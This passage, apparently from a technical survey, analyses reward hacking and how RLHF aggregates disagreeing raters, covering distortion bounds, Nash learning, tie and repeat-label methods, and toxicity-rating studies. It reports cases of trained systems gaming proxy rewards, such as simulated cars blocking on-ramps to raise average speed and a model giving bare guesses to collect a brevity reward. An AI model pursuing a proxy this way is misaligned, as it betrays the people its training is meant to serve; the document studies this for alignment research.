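One test case is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. The proxy reward is average speed, and the true reward is the negative of total commuting time. In ordinary traffic, the two rise together. But cars trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward fell from about −2,280 to −57,380.

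Laidlaw and colleagues judge this result by everyone's total commuting time. If we took each driver's own commute as a candidate true reward, drivers already on the highway would presumably have gained.

To adapt the definition to raters, we can compare each rater's expected reward with what she would get from the reference policy. If the reference policy is the coin flip between B and C, both raters in the two-rater example are worse off with A. If the reference policy always gives D instead, switching to A raises each rater's expected reward from 0.5 to 1 and passes the test, even though the coin flip would have given each of them 5.

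In the five-rater example, the outcome also depends on how strongly the raters feel. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often, and the three majority raters value A at 10 and C at 0. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the group's comparisons gives rewards of about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. The table shows the policies that result as the developer weakens the KL penalty τ, and their value to a majority rater who values B at 1 or at 9.

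| Policy | A | B | C | Pooled reward | Majority rater, B worth 1 | Majority rater, B worth 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.93 | 3.67 | 6.33 |
| τ = 1 | 38% | 51% | 11% | 1.26 | 4.29 | 8.39 |
| τ = 0.25 | 23% | 77% | 0.2% | 1.47 | 3.05 | 9.21 |
| τ = 0.1 | 5% | 95% | 0% | 1.53 | 1.41 | 9.05 |

If B is worth 1 to the majority raters, their true reward rises at first, because training removes C, and then falls well below where it started, while the proxy reward keeps rising. This is the usual pattern of reward hacking. If B is worth 9 to them, their true reward stays far above its value under the reference policy, and it seems more natural to say that they accepted their second choice. The comparisons and the pooled reward are the same in both cases.

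Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a bound that shows how far training can go before a loss becomes possible. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and measure each reward in units of its standard deviation under that policy. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Here χ² measures how far the policy has moved. It is the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, averaged over the responses the new policy gives, minus 1. Like the KL divergence, χ² is zero if the policy hasn't changed, but it grows much faster when a rare response becomes common.

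At τ = 1, this bound guarantees a gain to any rater whose reward has a correlation above about 0.15 with the pooled reward. The required correlation rises to 0.54 at τ = 0.25 and 0.73 at τ = 0.1. A majority rater who values B at 1 has a correlation of 0.41, so she is guaranteed to gain at τ = 1 but not at the two weaker penalties, where she loses. One who values B at 9 has a correlation of 0.96, so she is guaranteed to gain at all three. A developer who has only pooled comparisons does not know these correlations.

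The correlation requirement is awkward for raters whose rewards correlate negatively with the pooled reward. As a developer starts to relax a very strong KL penalty, each rater's expected reward changes in proportion to the covariance between her reward and the pooled reward, so raters with a positive correlation gain at first and raters with a negative correlation lose from the start.

In the Pell Grant example, low-income students' reward has a correlation of −1 with the pooled reward, because they prefer the response that the pooled reward scores lower. By this definition the pooled reward is not a proxy for theirs, so their loss cannot count as hacking. This makes some sense, because training followed other people's wishes rather than exploiting a flaw in how the reward model captured theirs. But a test for who gets hurt should include the people most opposed to the pooled reward, so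 for that purpose it is better to keep the comparison with the reference policy and drop the correlation requirement.

Comparing a policy with a reference policy is practical because developers can ask people to make the comparison. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) collect preferences between the behavior of a policy trained on a proxy and that of a reference policy, and use them to correct the proxy. They assume one true reward, but a developer could record each rater's answers separately and count how many raters prefer the reference policy.

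Single comparisons would not be enough, though. In the two-rater example, rater 1 prefers A to C but prefers B to A. If she compared A with the response chosen by the coin flip between B and C, she would choose each policy half the time and appear indifferent, even though the switch to A left her four points worse off. Raters would need to use both assistants for a while and then say which they would rather keep.

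The test's main weakness is that it depends on the reference policy, which may already serve some groups badly. If the college chatbot had never mentioned the Pell Grant, the test would not count its continued omission as a loss for low-income students. When two groups want opposite things, almost any change from the reference policy makes one of them worse off, so we would still have to decide what share of raters it is acceptable to make worse off.

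### Comparing with what a majority would prefer

A policy fails another test if most raters would do better under some other available policy. This test does not depend on a reference policy. Always giving B fails in the five-rater example because three raters would do better if the assistant always gave A. Always giving A fails in the two-rater example because both raters would do better with the coin flip.

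This test fits the common idea that it is unfair for a few people to get their way over most of the others. Like the losing share, it doesn't require raters to share a scale, but it treats small and large losses alike. Suppose all five raters do share a scale, and the two in the minority value A at 0 and B at 10. If the three in the majority value A at 10 and B at 9, switching from A to B means that three people lose one point each and two people gain ten points each. Under this test the switch is hacking, just as it would be if the three had lost nine points each.

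It also gives minorities no protection. Omitting the Pell Grant information passes easily, because 80% of students prefer the response without it.

Cycles in majority preferences cause a different problem. In the population with equal groups ranking the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A policy of always giving the same response would therefore count as a hack whichever response it gave, even if the developer had adopted it to fix the previous hack.

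Halpern and colleagues describe how a maximal lottery can deal with cycles. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses whose responses win, on average, at least as many comparisons as they lose against those from any other distribution. In the cycle, it gives each response a probability of one-third. A training method called Nash learning from human feedback searches for such a policy directly by having policies compete against one another, so it doesn't need a single score for each response.

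But this does not solve the two raters' problem. The coin flip between B and C is a maximal lottery, and so is always giving A, because neither loses more comparisons than it wins against any alternative. A method based only on which policy wins each comparison can't distinguish a policy worth 5 to each rater from one worth 1.

### Losses for everyone

Under the strictest test, a change is hacking only if it leaves every rater worse off. The two-rater switch meets this test, but the five-rater switch doesn't, because two raters get their favorite response. For the same reason, no other policy could be better for all five.

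A change that hurts everyone it affects is hard to defend. Testing for such a change requires no vote and no common scale, and nobody can reply that the losers were outvoted. The test can also detect failures that comparisons between single responses do not reveal. With an unrestricted reward model, the pooled reward respects unanimous preferences, so training cannot raise it by replacing one response with another that everybody likes less. The two raters still lost because the coin flip mixed responses. Ordinary assistants also mix responses, by sampling and by answering many different requests.

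This test is too lenient because a change passes if it satisfies just one person. With a million users, a policy could harm 999,999 of them and still not count as hacking. The Pell Grant change would also pass, as would almost any other change on which people have opposite preferences.

Neither a veto for any rater who loses nor a majority vote is precise enough on its own to decide whether a change is reward hacking. The share of raters who lose is more informative if the developer also reports which policy was used for comparison. If every rater does worse than under the reference policy, the change counts as reward hacking on all three tests. If 20% or 60% do worse, the label matters less than how much they lost and whether another policy could have avoided those losses.

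### Competing objectives

The choice of true reward also matters when the competing rewards come from different objectives instead of different people. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, study training that combines a primary reward, such as giving the correct answer, with an auxiliary one, such as keeping the answer short. They call it multi-reward hacking when the policy that maximizes the combined reward has a lower true reward than another policy that scores lower on the combined reward.

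The paper's mathematical model compares two behaviors. The first, such as a short guess, always earns the auxiliary reward and earns the primary reward with probability η. The second, such as a long attempt to solve the problem, earns both rewards with probability η, and when it doesn't, it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ. If η and ρ are both below 1, any rule that treats the two rewards equally and gives credit for earning just one of them favors the guess, because the guess always earns at least one. The paper proves that an idealized version of a common training algorithm then converges to always guessing.

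Whether this is hacking depends on the true reward. If only correctness matters, it is hacking whenever ρ is above zero. If the true reward gives correctness a weight of w_P and brevity a smaller weight of w_A, it is hacking only when

ρ × w_P > w_A

Suppose long attempts succeed half the time, so ρ is 0.5. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the left side is 0.45 and guessing is a hack. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the left side is 0.3 and guessing is the better policy. The model, its training and its responses are the same in both cases.

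Li and colleagues also trained language models on mathematics problems, giving one reward for a correct answer and another for a response under 200 tokens. They measured pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts is correct. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B.

| Training | pass@4 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
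| Correctness and brevity, added together | 0.220 | 9 |
| Brevity counted only if the answer is correct | 0.581 | 175 |

Adding the rewards taught the model to give a bare guess. If correctness is the true reward, this is a hack by the paper's definition, because another policy scores 0.581, but not by the reference-policy test, because the untrained model scored only 0.076. When the researchers replaced the brevity reward with one for negative answers, which are right on only about 5% of problems, adding the rewards reduced pass@4 to 0.041, so the resulting policy is a hack by both tests.

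These rewards represent objectives, not people, which limits what the results can show about raters. The paper's remedy relies on putting correctness ahead of brevity, which wrongs nobody, but the paper lists as a limitation that there may be several primary rewards, or none that deserves priority. The rewards of high-income and low-income students, for example, are both primary. The weights in the formula could still represent two users, one who cares mostly about correct answers and one who cares nearly as much about short ones. They could use the same assistant and disagree about whether its training had led to reward hacking, and each would be right by their own standard.

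Training records cannot settle such a disagreement. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies models trained with an automatic checker that accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones. Suppose the checker goes from accepting 50% of responses to accepting 60%, while the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%. The reward has gone up, but correct responses have fallen from 45% to 42% of the total.

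Moya and colleagues prove that no one can detect this even from a complete record of training, including every response, reward and gradient. Training uses only the checker's verdicts, so the record would look the same if every accepted response had been correct. The same reasoning applies to pooled rewards, because once a developer has fitted the pooled reward, training the policy no longer uses individual raters' preferences. The record therefore looks the same whichever raters end up worse off.

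Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted responses to find out which are correct. For a pooled reward, an audit would mean showing the trained model's responses to identifiable raters and asking each rater how the model compares with its earlier version. Moya and colleagues can treat an auditor's verdict as the truth because they assume that each response is either correct or not. But two raters acting as auditors could give opposite verdicts on the same response without either being mistaken.

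## Populations of users: how much average benefit pooled training can lose

Besides counting the raters who lose, we can judge a policy by how much of the highest possible average benefit it gives users. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with distortion, a concept from voting theory. Distortion is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could give users, divided by the average utility they get from the trained policy. A distortion of 1 means that training lost no average utility, and a distortion of 2 means that users got half of what they could have had on average. The distortion of a training method is its worst result over all possible populations, even when it can train on unlimited comparisons.

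### Users who choose with some randomness

In this model, the people who use the assistant also supply the comparisons. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between two responses with some randomness:

P(user prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to one person instead of the whole pool. β is the same for everyone and sets how reliably people choose what they value more. At β = 5, a user picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99.3% of the time, but picks a response worth 0.1 over one worth 0 only about 62% of the time.

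This randomness gives the developer some evidence of how much people care. In the earlier example, two raters each had a favorite worth 10 and a compromise, A, worth 1. With those utilities divided by 10 and β = 5 for both raters, the rater whose favorite is B picks it over A 99% of the time, while the other picks A over B only 62% of the time. B therefore beats A in 68% of comparisons, and so does C.

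### Why win rates don't reveal average utility

The chance of choosing a response follows a logistic curve, which flattens as the response's advantage in utility grows, so strong preferences count for less than they should in pooled win rates. If the chance rose in a straight line instead, pooled win rates would show exactly how far apart the average utilities were.

In the college-advice chatbot example, mentioning the Pell Grant is worth 1 to a low-income student and 0 to a high-income student, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving it out is worth 0 to the low-income student and 0.1 to the high-income student. At β = 5, the low-income student's chance of picking the response she prefers is 49 percentage points above even, and the high-income student's is 12 points above even. The low-income student has ten times as much at stake but only about four times the effect on the comparisons. Since high-income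 students outnumber low-income students four to one, the two responses practically tie, with 50.07% of comparisons going to the one that mentions the grant, although its average utility is 0.2 and the other's is 0.08.

Gölz and colleagues use a population like this to prove that some loss is unavoidable. Suppose there are 100 responses, only one of which mentions the grant, and 19.9% of students have low incomes, which makes every win rate exactly 50%. The comparisons are then coin flips whichever response contains the information, so no method can do better than guess. A guess is worth about 0.08 on average, when the right response would be worth 0.2. As the number of responses grows and the majority's preference becomes weaker, the ratio approaches

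(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below this value, which is about 2.5 at β = 5. The formula divides the slope of the logistic curve at zero, where the weakest preferences lie, by its average slope between zero and the strongest possible preference. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a user might pick her least preferred response over her favorite 1% of the time. That gives β = 4.6 and a distortion of 2.34, which they consider reasonable for a worst case.

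Several comparisons per user could break the tie. Suppose each student compares one response with two others and makes the two choices independently. The grant response wins both times for 31% of students, because low-income students pick it consistently, while any other response wins both times for 25%. Using this difference requires keeping each student's answers together, and pooling separates them. Gölz and colleagues prove that, however many comparisons each user gives, the same lower bound applies to any method that almost never chooses a response that loses to every other response by majority. This includes standard reward training when nothing keeps the model close to a reference policy.

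### How much standard training can lose

Without a KL penalty, standard training selects the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues prove lower and upper bounds on its distortion, and their formulas give the following values.

| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Standard training: at least | Standard training: at most |
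|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

For large β, the minimum for any method is about β/2, and the minimum for standard training is about β. The upper bound for standard training grows with the square of β.

The guarantee weakens as users become more reliable (higher β), because their choices then reveal less about how much they prefer a response, even though they reveal more about which one they prefer. When choices have no randomness, the bounds no longer limit the loss.

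Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between the responses of two anonymous models, uses the same calculation to rank chatbots. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model could therefore benefit users much less on average than a lower-ranked one.

Limiting how far the policy can move from the reference policy can make the loss much larger. Here is a small version of the population used to prove this, with β = 5.

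| Share of users | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Suppose most users love C, but the reference policy gives A and B about half the time each and almost never gives C. If the KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, training can move all the probability to A or to B, but it can't make C common. The best available policy is to give A.

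Now suppose nearly every comparison in the training data involves C. A beats C 3.2% of the time, while B beats C 3.6% of the time because a few users like B very much. The reward model scores B higher than A, so training moves to B. On average, users get less than a sixth of the benefit they could have had, although A would win 71% of direct comparisons with B.

The loss grows exponentially with β. In the paper's version of this population at β = 10, the minority is one user in 2,200 and the distortion is about 220. The paper also shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large at any β if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently.

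However, the example needs an extreme reference policy. For the trained policy to give B 99% of the time at β = 5, the reference policy's probability of C must be below roughly 10^−60.

Otherwise training would use some of its KL allowance on C. A particular long text can be that improbable, but a kind of response the model already writes occasionally is not.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to this mismatch between the responses that people compare and the responses that the reference policy gives. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The reply analyzes a version of standard training that clips extreme rewards before adjusting the policy. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to β and to the size of the mismatch. If the compared responses come from the reference policy, distortion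 is at most proportional to β, which is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. Developers are therefore fairly well protected if they collect comparisons of their model's own responses, but may not be if they reuse comparisons of other models' responses.

### Nash learning on a three-response cycle

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) explains that in Nash learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a model to predict how often people prefer one response to another. The developer then looks for a policy that no other policy beats on those predictions. If nothing limits the KL divergence, this policy is a maximal lottery.

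In this example, ten users always choose the response they rank higher. Three rank the responses A-B-C, four rank them B-C-A and three rank them C-A-B. A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. The table shows the share of comparisons each response wins minus the share it loses.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | +0.4 |
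| C | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

B has the highest Borda count, so standard training without a KL penalty would always give B. A policy that always gave A would beat it, and any other single response can be beaten in the same way. The solution is a mixture that ties with every rival. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three responses.

- Against a rival that always gives A, the mixture scores −0.2b + 0.4c. This is zero if b = 2c.
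- Against a rival that always gives B, it scores 0.2a − 0.4c. This is zero if a = 2c.
- The probabilities add up to 1, so the mixture gives A 40% of the time, B 40% and C 20%. It also breaks even against C.

Training can find this mixture by having a policy compete against itself. If the policy starts with equal probabilities, B does best and becomes more common. That helps A, which beats B, and then C, which beats A. The policy keeps cycling, but with small enough steps the average of its successive versions approaches the 40-40-20 mixture.

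When there is a limit on the KL divergence, it applies to the rivals too. The Nash policy then wins at least half its comparisons against every policy the developer could have chosen. One of these is the policy with the highest average utility, and the developer doesn't need to know which one it is. Gölz and colleagues turn this into a guarantee by enclosing the logistic curve between straight lines:

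win rate − ½ ≤ β × (¼ × Nash policy's average utility − s × best policy's average utility)

Here s is the average slope of the logistic curve between 0 and β. The left side is at least zero, so the Nash policy achieves at least 4s times the best possible average, or 39% at β = 5. This exactly matches the lower bound for all methods. The guarantee holds for any reference policy, any KL limit and any way of choosing pairs, provided every pair has some chance of being compared. In the example where standard training moved to B, Nash learning would move to A, which wins direct comparisons with B.

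Nash learning can still lose most of the available benefit. With two responses and no KL limit, it picks the one that wins more comparisons. If 19% of the students had low incomes instead of 20%, it would leave out the Pell Grant, and average utility would be 0.08 when 0.19 was possible.

The method's handling of cycles matters more if cycles are common. If three people rank three responses at random, the majority preferences form a cycle one time in 18. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) gives bounds for larger groups. It notes that random rankings are a poor model of real preferences, but that cycles also occur in real data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of the work connecting alignment with Nash learning and maximal lotteries is still in preprint and is not settled practice.

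### Distortion in real ratings

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion in an ordinary population rather than a worst case, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities, gave each training method one simulated comparison per person, and judged the resulting policies by the ratings of people left out of training. They compared each policy with the best single policy for the whole population and for five overlapping groups, defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home.

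Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 in whichever group fared worst. This loss is mild, especially since the simulated choices were random only in breaking ties, so the theory gave no guarantee. But an untrained policy that picked coffees at random did better by this measure, at 1.12. Training had raised the average benefit for the population while lowering it for several groups.

In a second study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played people with 16 profiles and rated six answers to why the sky is blue. Nash learning had a worst-group distortion of 1.36, compared with 1.74 for the random policy, which gave false answers a third of the time. Training for the whole population is more likely to help every group when some responses are bad for nearly everyone.

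Neither study tested standard reward training, and the researchers chose some groups for having preferences that differed from the average. Four coffees are also a poor proxy for a chat assistant's responses.

Brodkey and colleagues propose a method that lets the policy depend on the groups a user belongs to. The method reduced worst-group distortion to 1.08 for the coffees and 1.07 for the answers. They prove that, with enough data, each group gets the same guarantee, relative to its own best policy, that Nash learning gives the whole population. If the members of a group share a favorite response and the KL limit allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1. Students with similar incomes share a favorite in the Pell Grant example, so neither income group would have to lose. But the company would need to know each student's income when it collected comparisons and when the assistant answered.

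### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Averaging utility across users requires a common scale, which Gölz and colleagues get by assuming that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that all users have the same β. But a person's choices depend only on β multiplied by the difference in utility. If a high-income student picks the response without the grant 62% of the time, she may care little which response she gets, with a utility difference of 0.1 and a β of 5, or she may care as much as anyone but choose carelessly, with a utility difference of 1 and a β of 0.5.

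Both cases produce the same comparisons but different average utilities. If high-income students care little, mentioning the grant has an average utility of 0.2 and leaving it out has 0.08. If they care a lot and choose carelessly, leaving it out has an average utility of 0.8. An assistant that always mentioned the grant would have a distortion of 1 in the first case and 4 in the second. To tell the cases apart, a developer would need evidence other than comparisons, such as whether the information changes where students apply.

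Distortion is a ratio, so it also depends on where zero is set on the scale of benefit. Suppose even the less useful response is worth 0.5 to every student, and the differences between responses are half as large as before. Doubling β to 10 keeps every choice probability the same as before. The averages are now 0.6 and 0.54, so choosing the worse response gives a distortion of 1.11 instead of 2.5.

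The model also assumes that people have settled utilities. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, so some of the ratings a developer averages may not reflect preferences.

Each bound concerns a single prompt with unlimited comparisons. If the loss on every prompt stays within a given factor of the best possible result, the total loss over all prompts does too. But the bounds leave out the errors that real reward models make because their comparisons are sparse.

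Gölz and colleagues call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient" for serving a varied population. It is not sufficient because an average doesn't show who gains and who loses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies this separately, asking which participants or groups generate the loss. In the Pell Grant example with the original utilities, switching from never mentioning the grant to always mentioning it raises average utility from 0.08 to 0.2 and lowers distortion to 1, but leaves 80% of users worse off. Whether a high average is necessary is open to dispute, since a developer who used max-min training to help the worst-off group might knowingly accept a lower one.

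## Repeated and abstaining raters: telling stable disagreement from error

The share of raters who lose and the average utility mean little unless each rater's preferences are stable. A developer who treats every mistake or forced choice as another true reward will count losses that no rater would experience.

Suppose 100 raters compare a short answer with a long one, and each answer gets 50 votes. The raters may share one noisy opinion, so that each would pick the short answer about half the time. They may form two groups of 50 with opposite preferences that never change. Or they may all find the answers equally good and choose at random because they cannot mark a tie. Only the second case gives the developer reason to think that a single policy will disappoint half the raters.

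Some even splits come from groups with settled, opposing views. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported privileges for the Bumiputera, the Malay and indigenous peoples, and 48% supported equal treatment. Random answers would not follow ethnicity and region, but 73% of Malay respondents favored the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia favored equal treatment.

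### What anonymous choices leave open

Preference data often consists only of anonymous choices between two responses. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that such data cannot distinguish the three explanations, no matter how many raters take part.

Their model gives each rater three possible answers on each occasion: +1 if she prefers response A, −1 if she prefers B, and 0 if she has no strict preference. Zero can mean a tie, a refusal to judge or an inability to compare the two. The average of her answers over many imagined occasions is her leaning, a number between −1 and 1. Three quantities then describe a comparison:

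- Aggregate preference, μ, is the average leaning of all raters. If A wins 70% of the votes, μ is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
- Stable disagreement, τ, is the variance of the leanings between raters. It is 0 if everyone has the same leaning, and 1 if half the raters always prefer A and half always prefer B.
- Non-binary mass, α, is the share of answers that are 0.

In the model, a rater whose answer is 0 picks each option with equal probability when the form requires a choice. The three explanations of the 50–50 split then look like this.

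| Explanation | μ | τ | α | Two different raters disagree | One rater contradicts herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One noisy opinion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Two settled camps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Forced choice between equals | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

Anonymous choices reveal μ but leave τ and α free within two limits. The share of undecided answers cannot exceed 1 minus the size of the lead, because undecided answers are coin tosses, which cannot produce a lead. Stable disagreement cannot exceed 1 minus the undecided share minus the square of the lead, because undecided answers and lopsided votes both limit how far raters can split into opposing camps.

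For an even split, τ and α can therefore take any non-negative values that sum to at most 1. If A wins 70–30, α can be as high as 0.6, and τ can be as high as 0.84 when α is zero. Every possible pair of values is consistent with some population, so collecting more anonymous choices does not narrow the range. A reward model that outputs a distribution of rewards has the same limitation if it learns from the same choices.

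The assumption that undecided raters choose as if flipping a fair coin is optimistic. If they tend to pick the longer response, the votes will show a preference for length that nobody holds, and even μ will be wrong.

### Asking the same rater twice

The last two columns of the table suggest a remedy. Suppose a rater picks A with probability p. If she judges the same comparison twice, and the two choices are independent apart from her leaning, she contradicts herself with probability 2p(1 − p). Two raters drawn at random disagree with probability 2P(1 − P), where P is the average of p over all raters. The difference is

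2P(1 − P) − average of 2p(1 − p) = 2 × (average of p² − P²) = 2 × variance of p

Leanings run from −1 to 1 and probabilities only from 0 to 1, so τ is four times the variance of p. This gives the result that Saravanan and colleagues prove:

disagreement between different raters − disagreement of a rater with herself = τ / 2

For example, suppose different raters disagree 40% of the time, and the same rater contradicts herself 15% of the time. The difference is 0.25, so τ is 0.5.

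When raters disagree 40% of the time, the vote splits about 72 to 28, and τ could be anything from 0 to 0.8. If τ is 0.5, five-eighths of the disagreement is stable. This would happen, for example, if 77% of raters held one view and 23% held the other, and each rater chose against their own view about 8% of the time.

Asking raters the same question twice cannot distinguish a noisy opinion from a forced choice between options they consider equal, since raters contradict themselves half the time in both cases. Letting raters abstain reveals α directly, but abstentions cannot distinguish a noisy opinion from a stable disagreement between two groups of raters. A developer who wants all three quantities needs both repeated questions and an option to abstain.

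The equation also holds for averages over many comparisons, so it is useful even when each comparison has only a few repeats. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who judged the same comparisons again after three days reversed 32% of their choices. The expected rate of disagreement between two randomly drawn raters is at most one half, so under this model the average stable disagreement among those people was at most 0.36.

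A rater's repeated choices may not be independent. A rater who remembers her first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which makes τ look too large. A real change of mind makes it look too small. An undecided rater who always picks the longer response will also appear to have a settled preference. Waiting before repeating a question and swapping the order of the responses would help.

Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data generated from the constructions in their proofs. Each comparison called for one of three actions: treating disagreement as noise, personalizing the response, or asking for more information. With anonymous choices alone, their rule picked the right action about as often as chance. It reliably identified all three actions only when it had both repeats and abstentions. These tests confirm the mathematics, but human raters may not behave like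 the model.

The paper's guarantee also requires about 15,000 repeat pairs and 61,000 single choices for 95% confidence on a single comparison whose τ and α are each 0.1 from the thresholds for action. These are worst-case figures, and the synthetic tests used at most 64 repeat pairs per comparison. Even 64 is far more than developers collect, so they would have to estimate stable disagreement for groups of similar comparisons.

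### Ties and multiple acceptable answers

Some training methods already accept more than two answers from raters. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bradley–Terry model so that training can use comparisons that raters marked as ties. This preserves information that a forced choice would lose, although a tie label does not show whether the rater liked both responses or neither.

The Malaysian study, *Hidden Consensus*, dropped the comparison altogether and let participants accept any number of the three responses to a prompt. The response in the third position had the most support on only 14 of 107 prompts, but a majority accepted it on 73. Recording only one winner per prompt would discard 80% of that response's acceptances.

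Many of those non-winning responses may not represent an opposing camp, since the same person could be content with two of them. But a person can accept two responses and still strongly prefer one, so these marks do not measure α. A developer would need to ask about preference and acceptability separately.

### Stable opinions about toxic comments

Content moderation researchers used repeat labels to separate opinion from error several years before this theory. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examines how well a toxic comment classifier satisfies individual raters instead of their majority. It compares the classifier's output with each rater's primary label, which is the label they would give most often if they judged the same comment attentively many times without remembering their earlier answers.

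Their main dataset, from the Google unit Jigsaw, had 1.8 million comments with 4 to 10 raters each and included 100,696 repeat judgments. If a rater departs from her primary label with probability f, she contradicts herself with probability 2f(1 − f), so the researchers could calculate f from how often raters contradicted themselves. Few comments had enough repeat judgments to estimate f separately, so the researchers grouped comments by how evenly their raters had split. In one group, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives an f of 17.6%.

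The next step removes the estimated noise from the votes. If 60% of raters in that group call a comment toxic, the share whose primary label is "toxic" is

(0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) = 0.65

Random slips pull a vote toward 50–50, so removing them makes the majority larger. If slips alone could account for the whole minority, the method treats the raters as unanimous.

The researchers then scored classifiers on ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A classifier with a popular design scored 0.973 against majority labels and 0.726 against primary labels. Its recall, the share of toxic labels it caught, fell from 0.827 to 0.499.

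Even a classifier that predicted the majority label perfectly would have scored only 0.73 against primary labels. It would have scored 0.70 against the raw individual labels, which include the noise, so noise explains only a small part of the shortfall. On a task with much less disagreement, choosing which meaning of a word fits a sentence, such a classifier got 99.7% of primary labels right.

The noise estimates are approximate. The researchers compared their correction with the rater's most frequent label in 2,662 cases where a rater had judged the same comment at least three times. The correction moved ROC AUC only 35.5% of the way from its uncorrected value to the value based on those labels.

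Even when raters' opinions are stable, someone has to decide whose to follow. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) predicts how each rater would judge an item and lets the developer choose which people or groups make up the jury that decides. *Venire* (2024) predicts individual judgments to find cases on which human moderators are likely to disagree, and sends those cases to a panel. On a toxicity dataset, its predictions of disagreement scored higher on all four reported measures when the model was given the raters' identities.

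Other work still treats disagreement mainly as error. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each comparison has one true preference and estimates it together with each rater's reliability, much as Dawid and Skene did with clinicians. It then gives less weight to comparisons on which reliable raters disagree. This weighting is sensible if the dissenters made mistakes. But the method measures reliability by agreement with the inferred preference, so a low-income student who always wants to hear about the Pell Grant could look unreliable in a dataset of mostly high-income students. Asking her again would show that her answers are consistent.

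### Why raters disagree about assistants

Toxicity is unusually contested, and disagreements about assistants may have other causes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. After leaving out cases with only ties or slight preferences, they found conflicting preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, one rater significantly preferred the first response and another the second.

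The researchers read samples of these disagreements and assigned causes, often more than one to the same pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
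| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Matters of style are the most common causes of disagreement, and errors contribute to only a minority of cases. Here "errors" means mistakes in the model's responses, which one rater may miss or take less seriously than another. The category does not measure how often raters make mistakes when choosing.

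Not all of these causes of disagreement point to different true rewards. Raters who like long answers and raters who like short ones plausibly have different rewards, if their tastes are stable. When a request is unclear, raters may want the same thing for the user but guess differently at what she meant. It is better to ask her, since her answer would settle the disagreement. If a rater overlooked a false statement, his vote is poor evidence that he prefers false statements.

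The causes given for the disagreements are also the researchers' interpretations. When three of the researchers independently classified the same examples, they agreed moderately (kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). The study shows that disagreements often have sensible explanations, but this does not prove that the same raters would make the same choices if asked again later.

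### Learning more from each rater

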